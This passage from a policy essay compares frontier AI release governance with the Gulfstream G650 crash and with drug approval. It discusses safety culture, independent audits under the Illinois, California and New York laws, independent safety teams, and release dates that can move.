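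A hold also depends on somebody being willing to call it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install. Culture makes it legitimate for a junior person to overrule a senior one or refuse to proceed, but that person still has to act. Documents are therefore weak evidence of a safety culture. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored 75% for risk culture because its framework mentions embedding "risk-aware practices" in daily work. Gulfstream might have scored well on the same basis, because its flight operations manual called an effective safety management system "the foundation" of a successful flight department. But when the G650 crashed, the company had not extended that system to flight testing.

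Investigators and flight testers also want an independent reviewer, preferably one who can stop the work. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require independence by barring the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barring fees that depend on the result. The auditor would get access to unredacted documents and have to describe any material departure from the law's requirements. DLA Piper (2026) reports that other governments are considering similar schemes. A draft federal bill would license the organisations that carry out audits, and Virginia has ordered a study.

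However, the Illinois auditor cannot stop a release, and an annual audit may come months after it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes another limit, which is that auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. An audit of this kind at Gulfstream could usefully have found that nobody was following the flight test manual, but it might not have found that the takeoff speeds were wrong.

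Still, checking compliance is an improvement on California's law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement there depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's new office can write rules for developers and might fill some of this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check not only a company's paperwork but also whether it actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. A good auditor could do this in Illinois as part of the assessment of internal controls that the law requires.

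Separating duties would have helped Gulfstream's overloaded lead engineer. The AI counterpart is a safety team that does not report to the people responsible for the launch. Barkett and colleagues want such teams to have the power to delay a release and managers to answer safety objections in writing. Neither California nor Illinois requires this. Their laws require developers to describe their internal governance, and the Illinois audit must also examine whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Outside evaluators provide some separation, but only while the developer gives them access. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside companies, which would give them better information, but people who work beside a team every day may find it harder to oppose its launch.

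The last remedy is a release date that can move. None of the three laws sets aside time for testing. California and Illinois let developers publish their transparency reports when they release the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object first. The waiting period proposed on LessWrong in November would change this, but it has not been adopted. For now, whether a date moves depends mostly on the company, as it did with Astra, or on unpredictable federal intervention.

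Cohen and colleagues suggest a compromise for drugs, a "holding tank" in which regulators would give approvals made just before a deadline a second review before the drugs went on sale. AI companies can do something similar by keeping the launch date but limiting who gets the model's most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra. This relieves some of the schedule pressure, because a team can launch on time and hold back the part it is still unsure about. It works only while the model stays on the company's own servers, and it doesn't prevent harm that occurs during the tests.
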